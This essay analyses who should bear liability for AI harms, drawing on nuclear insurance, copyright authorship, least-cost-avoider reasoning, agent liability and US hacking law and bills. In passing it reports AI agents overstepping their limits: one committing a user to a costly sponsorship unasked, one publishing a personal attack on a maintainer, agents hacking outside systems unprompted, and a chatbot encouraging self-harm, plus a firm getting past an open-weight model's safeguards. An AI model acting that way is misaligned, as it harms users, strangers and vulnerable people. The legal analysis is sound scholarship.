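Nuclear insurers have few accidents to study, but engineers can estimate the risk from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. If a cooling pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and its backup fails to start one time in 100, the chance of both failing that year is 1 in 100,000. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and at Fukushima a single tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup power.

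Trout expects insurers to make similar calculations for AI. Insurers could measure how often testers get past a model's safeguards, but they couldn't tell from these tests how many people want to make a pathogen, or how many would succeed with the model's help. Attackers also look for the weakest safeguard and share what they find, so an estimate could be out of date within weeks.

The lack of data doesn't rule out an insurance scheme. Congress had very little data in 1957, when it set the first cap on nuclear liability at $560 million. Private insurers could provide only $60 million of that, so the federal government agreed to cover the other $500 million. The industry's shared pool gradually replaced the government's share after 1975. An AI scheme might also need public money at first, and Trout expects governments to cover the risks private insurers can't. The government would then subsidise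 AI developers more openly than it now subsidises reactor owners.

AI can also cause more kinds of harm than nuclear power can. A nuclear accident releases radiation from a known site with a known operator. An AI system might help someone make a weapon, shut down a power grid or poison a water supply, and investigators may not know which model was involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity should require. Exclusive liability would make those disputes more consequential because an event's classification could determine who pays. If the water poisoning counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the developer would pay for all the damage and the water company would pay nothing, even if it had ignored instructions to supervise the agent.

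The nuclear precedent doesn't support placing liability on the AI developer. Some countries let victims sue only the operator, not the company that designed the reactor. An AI developer is more like that designer, and a deployer, which runs the system every day, is more like the operator. Trout chooses the developer because he expects deployers to have less control as models become more autonomous. That may well be right, but the argument depends on how AI works, and nuclear law offers little support for it.

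A shared pool would also be harder for AI developers to build than for nuclear reactor owners. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor. Ten AI developers would have to pay $1.5 billion each to raise the same amount, or $20 billion each to raise $200 billion. If all ten used the same flawed safety method, several might need the money at once.

Trout hopes that developers who share the cost of accidents would also watch each other, as nuclear companies do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. The institute once helped force out a utility's top executives by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator. But the industry set it up in 1979, after Three Mile Island and 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act, so insurance alone hadn't produced that kind of oversight.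 Most utilities then also served separate regions, so they could discuss their weaknesses without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers would have to reveal theirs to direct rivals.

Nuclear operators also need a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down an unsafe plant, so they have a strong reason to be careful even when an accident could cost more than the cap. Trout agrees that insurance can't fully replace regulation. Frontier developers in the United States don't need a licence to train or release a model, so a cap adopted now would weaken one of the few legal pressures on them to prevent the largest disasters.

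## Whether severity should change who counts as the author

The proposals for strict liability, shields and caps all determine who pays for a disaster regardless of who wrote the text or code that caused it. Some legal scholars argue that a person or company that takes credit for AI-generated work should also take the blame when it goes wrong. If they are right, an enormous harm might be a reason to reconsider who the author was.

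### Credit and blame

The symmetry argument grew out of a theory about causation in copyright. *Causing Copyright* (Balganesh, 2017) introduces the theory with the case of David Slater, a wildlife photographer who left his camera on a tripod in Indonesia, where a macaque pressed the button and photographed itself. Slater had supplied the camera, chosen the settings and hoped for a close-up, but the US Copyright Office announced that a photograph taken by a monkey has no human author. In Balganesh's view, the Office had decided that Slater didn't cause the picture in the way that copyright requires.

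He thinks courts already make such judgments about causation under other names, and should make them openly by borrowing the two steps of negligence law. A claimant would first show that the work would not exist without her actions. The court would then ask whether her connection to it was close enough to deserve copyright. The causes of any work, like those of any injury, go back indefinitely. *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock* traces them, in principle, to the Big Bang. Courts therefore have to choose which causes count.

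Balganesh bases the link between tort and copyright law on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's observation that people ordinarily get credit for the good outcomes of what they do and discredit for the bad ones. Tort law assigns the discredit and copyright law the credit. Both require a responsible human being, so neither can hold an animal or a machine responsible.

The similarity between these two bodies of law doesn't mean that the same person must be responsible under both. Alhadeff makes that further claim about copyright infringement in *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrial Causation in AI-Generated Outputs*. A painter who copies Mickey Mouse gains an author's rights but also risks a lawsuit. If the painter kept the rights while the paintbrush company was liable for the copying, the painter would have no reason to stop. So Alhadeff argues that if the law makes either the user or the AI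 company the author, the other should not be liable for infringing copies.

If liability for injuries followed credit for the work, developers could opt out of liability by giving up the credit. Many AI companies claim no copyright in what their models produce, and OpenAI's terms assign whatever rights it has to the user. Under this rule, that assignment would also make the user liable for harm caused by a defective model. The paintbrush comparison fails here too, because a company that sells poisonous paint is liable to the people the paint sickens even though the company is not the painter.

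Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, told Georgia Smith in an interview for the professional body BCS that he is "not sure that authorship is about responsibility and accountability" as a legal matter. He thinks copyright exists to encourage useful works, so the law should protect AI output if protection produces more of it. A person or company could still be liable for harm the output causes.

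Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Smith that treating a product as an author is the first step towards treating it as a legal person, which companies could use to shift liability. When a plane crashes because of its design, she said, the manufacturer is responsible, not the plane. A law that recognised AI authors and kept developers fully liable could satisfy both Abbott and Hickok. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI is already a move towards such a law.

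Hickok's worry is still reasonable, because at least one scholar would give AI systems a legal personality that reduces developers' liability. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Michael Goodyear imagines a student who asks a chatbot for a love song and gets lyrics close to Taylor Swift's. He would treat the AI system as the infringer and hold the developer liable only for its own conduct, such as failing to fix a problem it knew about. That may work for lyrics, since the owner can complain before losing much. Goodyear suggests the idea could inform AI liability more broadly, but it works less well as the possible harm grows. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the developer may not learn of the problem until there is an outbreak.

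### Works with no author

Abbott argued for his view of authorship in court on behalf of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who tried to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thaler listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's sole author. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025.

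In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit relied on the Copyright Act of 1976. Under the Act, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer of ownership needs a signature. Machines have no lifespans, heirs or signatures. The judges added that an author need not meet every one of these conditions, since a childless person can be an author, but that the statute as a whole makes sense only if authors are human.

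Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors. Under the Act, an employer is "considered the author" of what an employee writes as part of her job. The court replied that Congress chose the word "considered" carefully, because a human being creates the work and the law instantly passes the author's position to the employer. The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to decide it.

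The court denied a rehearing, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to take the case, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Supreme Court's denial leaves the ruling in place but doesn't endorse it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still consider the human authorship requirement in another case.

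*Thaler* concerned a picture that its owner said no human had made. Most AI-generated work involves some human contribution, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains how much is enough for copyright. People keep the copyright in whatever they write or draw themselves, and in creative changes to AI output or a creative arrangement of it. Prompts alone don't give a user enough control to count as the author of the output, at least with the technology available at the time. In 2023, for example, the Office protected the text and layout of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the images, which the AI service Midjourney had generated. The report finds no need for new legislation.

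Jason Allen is challenging this approach in a federal court in Colorado over a Midjourney picture that won a state fair prize in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office argues in its *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he chose his favourite from a set of machine-made images and then modestly revised it. The case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

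A work can have no author under copyright law and still have a liable party, because that law determines only who may stop others from copying the work. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that an ordinary alphabetical phone book is not original enough for copyright, but a company that printed the wrong number for a poison hotline in one could not defend itself by saying that the book had no author.

Authorship also varies by country for reasons unrelated to injuries. British law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author, as Cohen Ganot (2025) explains in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*. The same AI-written medical leaflet could therefore have an author in London but not in New York, even if it caused the same harm in both cities.

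### Why journals refuse AI authors

Scientific journals do tie authorship to accountability, and they do it deliberately. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions, all of which an author must meet:

- contributing substantially to the research;
- drafting the paper or critically revising it;
- approving the final version;
- agreeing to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work.

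The committee excludes AI systems because they can't meet the last condition, and *Nature* and MIT Press give the same reason. Most publishers follow a similar rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). In 2023 a nursing journal listed ChatGPT as a co-author and later removed it in a correction.

The accountability that journals want is narrower than legal liability. An author has to answer questions about the data, help investigate errors, and correct or retract the paper. The penalty is often a damaged career. In 1991 the biologist David Baltimore resigned as president of Rockefeller University after defending a co-author, Thereza Imanishi-Kari, whom investigators had accused of faking data. Cohen Ganot uses the case to show that co-authors answer for each other. She says Imanishi-Kari committed misconduct, but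 a federal appeals panel cleared Imanishi-Kari in 1996.

Journal authorship rules would not compensate a patient harmed by treatment based on a bad paper. She would have to prove negligence or some other legal wrong, and a careful author would not owe her damages just for being listed. The rules also set the same four conditions for authorship whatever is at stake, whether a study tests hay fever tablets or a vaccine for a billion people.

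### Credit for AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians are now arguing about the same rule in a field where mistakes rarely injure anyone. OpenAI is the only listed author of its 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck told the Computational Complexity bloggers that the whole company had achieved the result, so the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof shouldn't be singled out. The blogger who reported this agreed with him about this paper but thought it raised difficult authorship questions for the future.

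*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, describes a February 2026 paper by four theoretical physicists who had relied heavily on ChatGPT. They credited the model through a fifth author, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil, who signed "on behalf of" it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for human beings. It makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of a published result, even if a machine found the argument. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they would credit an AI system that produced a valid proof. Michael Harris, who helped write the Declaration, concedes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that its position is political and doesn't follow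 logically from the concept of an author. OpenAI has acknowledged concerns about attribution and about who answers for correctness, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*

A company's name on a paper is better for accountability than a model's name, because a company can issue a correction and appear in court. But readers can't learn from the company's name which person checked the proof. A computer proof checker reduces the need for a human guarantee, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

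None of these practices should affect liability. Suppose a company publishes a flawed proof that an encryption method is secure, banks adopt the method, and thieves empty a million accounts. The banks would sue whoever had carelessly vouched for the method or broken a promise about it. The company that ran the model could not avoid liability by pointing out that the model was listed as the paper's author, and who found the proof would not depend on how much was stolen.

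### Naming AI companies as co-authors

Cohen Ganot argues that the copyright and tort questions should be considered together because both fields are about control. Copyright gives an author control over how others use a work, while tort law imposes duties on people who can prevent harm. She concludes that those who hold exclusive rights in a scientific paper should generally answer for misconduct in it.

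She rejects AI systems as authors, but thinks a company whose model contributed substantially to the research might become a co-author and bear liability for misconduct. She thinks a company can meet all four of the medical editors' conditions for authorship, because it can approve a manuscript and accept legal responsibility. She also thinks courts should refuse to enforce contracts that let a company accept authorship while disclaiming liability.

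Cohen Ganot's main example is a search for antibiotics at MIT. Researchers trained a model on about 39,000 compounds, each labelled by how well it worked against MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium that kills more than 10,000 Americans a year. They used the model to screen 12 million other compounds and tested promising ones in the laboratory. She objects that the scientists took all the credit and responsibility for predictions they could not fully trace, from a model they did not fully control.

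The example doesn't support her well. The scientists trained the model themselves, checked its predictions with other models and ran the laboratory tests. Their software, Chemprop, is an open-source package from MIT. No outside company seems to have had enough control to be an author.

Cohen Ganot has a stronger case when researchers rely on a commercial model that they can't inspect. If a hidden fault in the model corrupts their analysis, it seems unfair for them to take all the blame. But making the company a co-author would create new problems. Authors must approve the final paper, and Cohen Ganot suggests that the company could delegate this approval implicitly. If its models contributed to 100,000 papers a year, it would have to read more than 270 a day to approve them properly, and approving them unread would defeat the purpose of requiring approval.

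Research misconduct is a poor label for most AI errors. Under US federal rules, it means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and it doesn't include honest error. A patient hurt by a faulty model is already better served by a claim for negligence or product liability, neither of which requires the company to be listed as an author. Severity also carries no extra weight under Cohen Ganot's test, because a company's control over the research is the same whether the paper later harms nobody or thousands.

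### A dosage table that harms one patient or a thousand

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI system for a table of painkiller doses for children. The right dose is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, so a 20-kilogram child should get 2 milligrams. The table lists 20 milligrams, but the doctor reads it too quickly and signs it.

In one version, the table goes up on a single ward and one child suffers brain damage before a nurse notices the mistake. In the other, a company copies the table into dosing software for 400 hospitals, and a thousand children suffer the same injury. The damages are $2 million per child, and the doctor has $1 million of insurance.

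| | One child | A thousand children |
|---|---|---|
| Author under US copyright law | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Professional who signed the original table | The doctor | The doctor |
| Total damages | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Share the doctor's insurance could cover | 50 percent | 0.05 percent |

Neither the doctor's prompt nor her signature would make her the author of the table, and copyright doesn't protect facts such as correct doses. Her signature does matter for liability, because it shows that she took responsibility for checking the table. If a careful doctor would have caught a tenfold error, she was negligent in both versions, and her hospital would normally be liable for her negligence too. The software company may be liable for copying the table unchecked, and the AI developer may be liable if its model was defective. A court might have to divide the damages among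 them.

It would be strange to call the doctor the author only after the thousandth injury, because she did the same thing at her desk in both versions and the software company made the decision that multiplied the harm. It would also be strange to call the developer the author just because no other party could pay $2 billion. A legislature that wants the developer to pay can make it strictly liable or require it to buy insurance, without treating it as the table's author. A court that adopted Mukherjee and Chang's functional equivalence would not need to separate the doctor's contribution from the model's.

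Severity should affect how carefully people check the table. Suppose one in a thousand such tables contains an error like this, and a panel of pharmacists would catch 90 percent of the errors for $20,000 a table. On the ward, the panel would prevent $1,800 of expected harm, so the doctor could reasonably skip it. For the software, it would prevent $1.8 million, so leaving it out would be negligent. Recalculating the doses might cost $200, which is worth spending even for one ward.

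### Fixing responsibility before the harm

Any rule that let severity decide authorship would also have a timing problem, because American copyright belongs to the author from the moment she creates a work, and the number of victims may not be known until years later.

Suppose the doctor adds several pages of her own advice to the table, which makes her their author. She sells the copyright to the software company in March, and by October a thousand children have been injured. If the number of injuries made the AI developer the author, the doctor would have sold something she never owned, and the hospitals would hold licences from a company with no right to grant them. The copyright might also expire on a different date, since its length usually depends on when the author dies.

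Honoré's principle makes people responsible for outcomes, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the injury that leads to tort liability comes after the finished work that earns copyright. Journals sometimes change a list of authors after publication, but when the nursing journal did so with ChatGPT, it was correcting a mistake about who had qualified in the first place.

The timing problem disappears if the law goes by the harm people can foresee when they make or release a work. Governments already require signatures on this basis. American states require licensed engineers to seal the plans for many buildings, and since 2002 chief executives of public companies have had to certify the companies' financial reports. A similar law could require a named doctor or pharmacist to approve any AI-drafted dosage table before a hospital used it.

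The stakes can also grow after the first signature, as they did when the software company copied the table. The law could require a new signature whenever someone uses the work much more widely or in a more dangerous way. The doctor would be responsible for the table on her ward, and a pharmacist at the software company would have to approve it for 400 hospitals, knowing how many children it could reach.

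A required signature makes people safer only if the person signing has time to check. If a proper review takes half an hour, a pharmacist can do 16 in an eight-hour day. If the AI system produces 200 tables a day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and her signature mainly identifies someone to blame. The law would need to limit how many tables one person may approve and protect her if she refuses. If an AI agent adjusts doses every few seconds, nobody could review each decision, so the person signing would have to certify the agent's testing and the maximum dose it could give.

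The signature would not compensate many victims either. Hickok told Smith that AI health advice lacks a doctor's professional knowledge and liability. A human signatory would supply both, but one doctor's insurance would cover almost none of a $2 billion loss. Developers might also argue that a professional's approval relieved them of responsibility. A law that requires a signature should therefore state that the signature doesn't relieve anyone else of responsibility.

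It can also leave authorship unchanged. A chief executive who certifies the accounts doesn't claim to have written them. Abbott favours disclosing that work is AI-generated instead of passing it off as a person's own. Two lines on the dosage table could do this, one stating that an AI system drafted it and the other naming the pharmacist who checked it.

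## Whether severity should change who pays: developer, deployer or user

A developer, a doctor and a software company all handled the incorrect dosage table before it injured a child, and each might have prevented the injury. One way to choose between them is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Someone who must pay for a $1,000 loss will spend $10 to prevent it, but will let it happen and pay if prevention would take $5,000.

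### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyers could have looked up each case in a few minutes, while the developer would have had to build a model that never invents one. The developer is better placed to prevent harm when a model can help someone make a nerve agent. An honest user can't remove that ability, but the developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or decide not to release it.

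Liability should not always move from the user to the developer as the harm grows, although these examples seem to suggest it. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a $5 billion lawsuit could still catch the mistake in a few minutes. If a chatbot reveals one woman's address to a stalker because the model memorised private data, only the developer can fix the fault, even though it harms only one person.

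Who should pay often depends more on how many tasks a model is used for than on the size of each loss. Suppose users can catch a certain error by spending $5 on each task, or the developer can fix it for $10 million. If people use the model for a million tasks, the fix costs $10 a task, so users should check for the error. At 100 million tasks, the fix costs 10 cents a task, so the developer should make it. The same comparison applies to small billing errors and dangerous medical advice.

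Severity matters to who should pay when one party's precaution isn't enough. Suppose an error occurs in one task in a hundred. A user's check costs $5 a task and catches 90 percent of errors, while a developer's safeguard costs $50 a task and prevents 99 percent. If each error costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10 a task. The check saves $9, but the safeguard would save less than $10 for its $50. If each error costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a task. The check still leaves $1,000 of that, and adding the safeguard saves another $990. Both precautions are now worth taking, so the law should give both the user and the developer a reason to take them. If the developer paid for all the harm, the user would have no financial reason to check, unless courts reduced the developer's bill by the user's share of the fault.

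Deliberate misuse needs a different answer because the threat of damages won't stop someone who is planning a mass murder, even though that person could prevent the harm at no cost. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to place liability on the party best able to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For a model that can help make a nerve agent, that party is usually the developer, or a deployer that can watch for suspicious accounts.

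### Finding the step that went wrong

The least-cost avoider is harder to identify when a person and an AI agent have worked on a task together for hours. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests that courts read the log of their interaction, find the step where the work departed from what the person had authorised, and ask who should have prevented that departure. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together when their plans fit each other and each adjusts to what the other does. Yao doesn't think AI systems share plans in this sense, and the danger is that users trust agents as if they did.

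Yao applies the framework to four cases, two of them about agents that exceeded their instructions. In the first, reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal and the agent chose the means. Customers usually aren't liable for a contractor's methods, so the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or asking him to confirm. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent power to sign contracts, he might bear part of the loss.

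A software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose changes and write blog posts, but hadn't reviewed this one. The operator and the developer could both be liable, depending on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and what review the software required before publication.

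*Mata* is different because the lawyers acted on what the AI system proposed, like professionals relying on a consultant. The system's developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the system presented invented cases as real ones it had retrieved, with no warning or source, but the lawyers are to blame if it labelled the cases as unverified.

In the last case, based on the suits against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot gradually starts encouraging self-harm unprompted. Yao compares the chatbot to an employee who abandons the job for a "frolic" of his own, which ends the employer's liability. The user, like that employer, is no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

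The framework also allows strict liability when someone uses AI as a simple tool and the tool is defective, or when the evidence needed to divide the blame is unavailable. If the evidence is missing because the developer kept poor logs, the court could hold that against the developer. Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds may work better when the responsible party can't pay.

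The size of the possible harm affects what developers must do. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require an agent to get confirmation before any step that is irreversible, affects other people, or has serious financial or legal consequences. It would also require the agent to show its sources and uncertainty, check that it is still pursuing the user's goals, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. But the risk of a step doesn't by itself determine who pays. In the tunnel case, the engineer installed code that the AI system proposed. The developer's share would depend on whether the system disclosed its assumption about dead sensors, regardless of the number of deaths.

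Contractor law is less lenient about dangerous work than this comparison suggests. A company that hires a demolition contractor can be liable for the contractor's negligence because the work is inherently dangerous. By the same reasoning, a company that tells an AI agent to run a chemical plant shouldn't escape liability by leaving the methods to the agent. The framework also barely covers deliberate mass murder. If an attacker asks for help with a nerve agent and gets exactly that, the work stayed within what the user authorised. The victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law to hold the developer liable.

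### Why an AI agent is not an employee

A more direct approach would treat the agent's user or deployer as its employer. Employers must pay for torts their employees commit at work, even if the employers were careful. Under this rule, known as *respondeat superior*, someone injured by a careless delivery driver can sue the delivery company. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) proposes a similar rule for AI.

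O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, which makes it difficult to apply employer liability to AI agents. A driver who runs a red light breaches a legal duty, so the company is liable. An AI agent that deletes a stranger's files has no legal duties, so it has committed no tort for which someone else could be held liable.

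Courts could ask instead whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. California, New York and Illinois already use this comparison when they define catastrophe to include acts that would be murder or theft if a human did them. O'Keefe would rather give agents real legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights, because future agents may do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. The human comparison seems adequate for defamation or a break-in, but it would work less well if a thousand copies of an agent placed harmless-looking orders that together overloaded a power grid.

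Even if an agent could commit a tort, a court would have to decide who employed it. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, while agency law assumes one principal and one agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave only a general instruction, and the developer says it made a general-purpose tool.

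Mukherjee and Chang would use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, treating its goals as a proxy for their intent, its predictions for their foresight and its safeguards for their reasonable care. A court would then trace how the developer, any company that retrained the model, the deployer and the user each contributed, and divide the blame among them. This could help after a disaster with many participants, although an agent's goals may be weak evidence of what its user wanted.

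Victims can often avoid the employment problem. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law treats AI systems as objects, and traces harm done by objects back to people through rules such as product liability and strict liability for animals. A deployer can also be negligent in supervising an agent, whether or not the agent committed a tort. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law needs only targeted changes, and would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness. That classification fits accidentally corrupted data better than data the developer deliberately chose, which looks more like a design decision.

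### The intent gap in hacking law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, also has a gap. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In the 2026 incidents, agents broke into outside systems although nobody at the AI companies had told them to. Paul Ohm told the Senate that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the current statute for a charge.

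Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, because everyone now knows what agents can do. That is a good argument for recklessness but weaker proof of intent, since a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work Jones Walker discusses, reply that courts have always inferred intent from conduct and attributed employees' knowledge to their companies. Their answer would work if engineers had watched a break-in and let it continue, but it would be much harder to apply if the company first heard about the attack from the victim.

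Greater damage doesn't close this gap. The statute allows a life sentence for some attacks that cause death, but only if prosecutors prove intent. If an agent shut down fifty hospitals without instructions, perhaps no one would be guilty under the statute, just as if it had copied one file.

Victims can also sue under the statute, but they must show a violation, and the statute expressly excludes claims over negligently designed software. Stanciuc reports Gabriel Weil's warning that no one could be liable for what rogue agents do. These limits make the warning convincing for this statute, but it goes too far as a description of all American law, because a hospital whose equipment was damaged by a rogue agent could still sue the developer for containing it carelessly.

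LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent attacks a computer. Ohm would add strict liability for serious physical injuries or deaths connected to such an attack. This rule depends on the kind of harm instead of the number of victims, so it avoids disputes over whether the death toll reached a threshold such as 100.

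### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to a Hawley news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham describes the bill as introduced, but LaCasse wrote the next day that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. If they did introduce it, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

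The announced version is stricter on developers than Hawley's earlier plan, which covered reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know that their system could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Every leading developer now has reason to know that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

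The test for operators, the people or businesses that run agents, is less clear. Mills describes liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, says the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. The difference would matter to the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness booking system. He knew he was running an agent, but probably didn't expect it to hack anything. If the agent itself must be reckless, courts would also have to apply a human state of mind to software.

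Murphy said executives could go to prison under the bill's criminal provisions. Prison is an unusual punishment for failing to take reasonable care, and courts might demand clearer proof of fault in criminal cases. Neither account mentions a minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

### Crimes people commit with a model

A bill about hacking would not help the victims of someone who uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, would protect developers in such cases. It recommends that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* likens this to a liability shield, though unlike Section 230 it is a limit on state penalties.

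Alston & Bird finds the proposal's reach unclear. The framework would also let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against developers, and ordinary negligence law seems to be one. Negligence damages compensate victims, so they may not count as a penalty. On this narrow reading, a family could still sue a careless developer, but Congress would override a law written for AI companies, such as the ARCH Act. On a broader reading, the family would lose its claim too. The narrow reading fits better with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's later statement that creators should be liable for what they build.

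Protecting developers from liability makes sense for many routine crimes. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a fake $20,000 invoice, the developer can't easily tell the request from an honest one, and the fraudster could have written the invoice without it. Police may catch the fraudster, who may have enough money to repay the victim. But if an attacker with $50,000 kills 200 people with a nerve agent, the damages at $10 million per death are $2 billion, and the attacker could pay only 0.0025 percent of them. The attacker may also have needed the model to succeed.

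How much the harm depended on the model is a better basis for liability than the number of deaths. Someone who drives a lorry into a crowd and kills eighty people may have used a chatbot to plan the route, but a paper map would have worked as well. Someone who poisons one person with a chemical that only an expert could normally make may have depended on the model completely. The developer has a much stronger case for protection in the first example, despite the higher death toll.

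### Contracts with smaller firms

Developers can also use contracts to pass losses to the businesses that deploy their models. Suppose a small company builds a medical chatbot on a developer's model, and its contract requires it to reimburse the developer for any claim over the chatbot's answers. The company has $3 million in assets and insurance. If one patient wins $500,000 from the developer, the company repays all of it. If the same fault injures 1,000 patients, the developer owes $500 million, but the company can repay only $3 million before going bankrupt, so the developer bears the other $497 million.

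Severity therefore changes who pays even though the contract and the liability rules stay the same. The small company pays for routine harms, and the developer pays for most of the disaster. This gives the developer little financial reason to fix frequent minor faults, even when one repair would protect every business that uses the model. The contract doesn't bind patients who never agreed to it, but if the developer was careful, and so owes them nothing under negligence law, they may be able to collect only the small company's $3 million.

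The ARCH Act would void such contracts for catastrophes. This would save a small company from bankruptcy but barely change what the developer pays, because the company could repay little anyway. A ban that covered routine harms, like the one the Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill would impose for frontier models, would affect the developer's incentives more. But it might go too far when a business ignores clear instructions or removes safeguards, because the business is then the least-cost avoider.

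### Models the developer no longer controls

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor, repair or shut down the copies people use. Users can also remove the safeguards. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got the Chinese model Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent.

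Whether the developer is the least-cost avoider depends on which point in time a court considers. The developer may be powerless once an attack begins, but before release it was the only party that could test the model for dangerous abilities and decide to keep the weights private. Liability for a catastrophic ability should therefore depend on what the developer could have known at release. A hospital that downloads the model and adapts it for patients is better placed to catch routine errors, because it can test the system for that job.

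A third company may have removed the safeguards in between. It could have avoided the harm just by leaving them in place, so it should share the liability. But it may be too small to pay, or nobody may be able to identify it. Foreign developers can also be hard to sue or collect from. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a registration requirement that could make them easier to sue but wouldn't put their assets within an American court's reach.

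### Who pays for three different harms

The table compares the approaches in three cases. In the first, a lawyer relies on an invented citation and costs a client $10,000. In the second, an agent doing a lawful task hacks a stranger's computers without being told to, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries. In the third, someone deliberately uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent that kills 200 people.

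| Approach | False citation | Unprompted hacking | Deliberate mass killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Usually the lawyer | Whichever of the developer, deployer and user was careless | The attacker, and possibly a careless developer |
| Interaction-based framework | The lawyer, or partly the developer if the system hid its uncertainty | Mainly the developer or deployer, with a share for a user who knowingly gave the agent too much freedom | The attacker, with ordinary law deciding whether the developer pays too |
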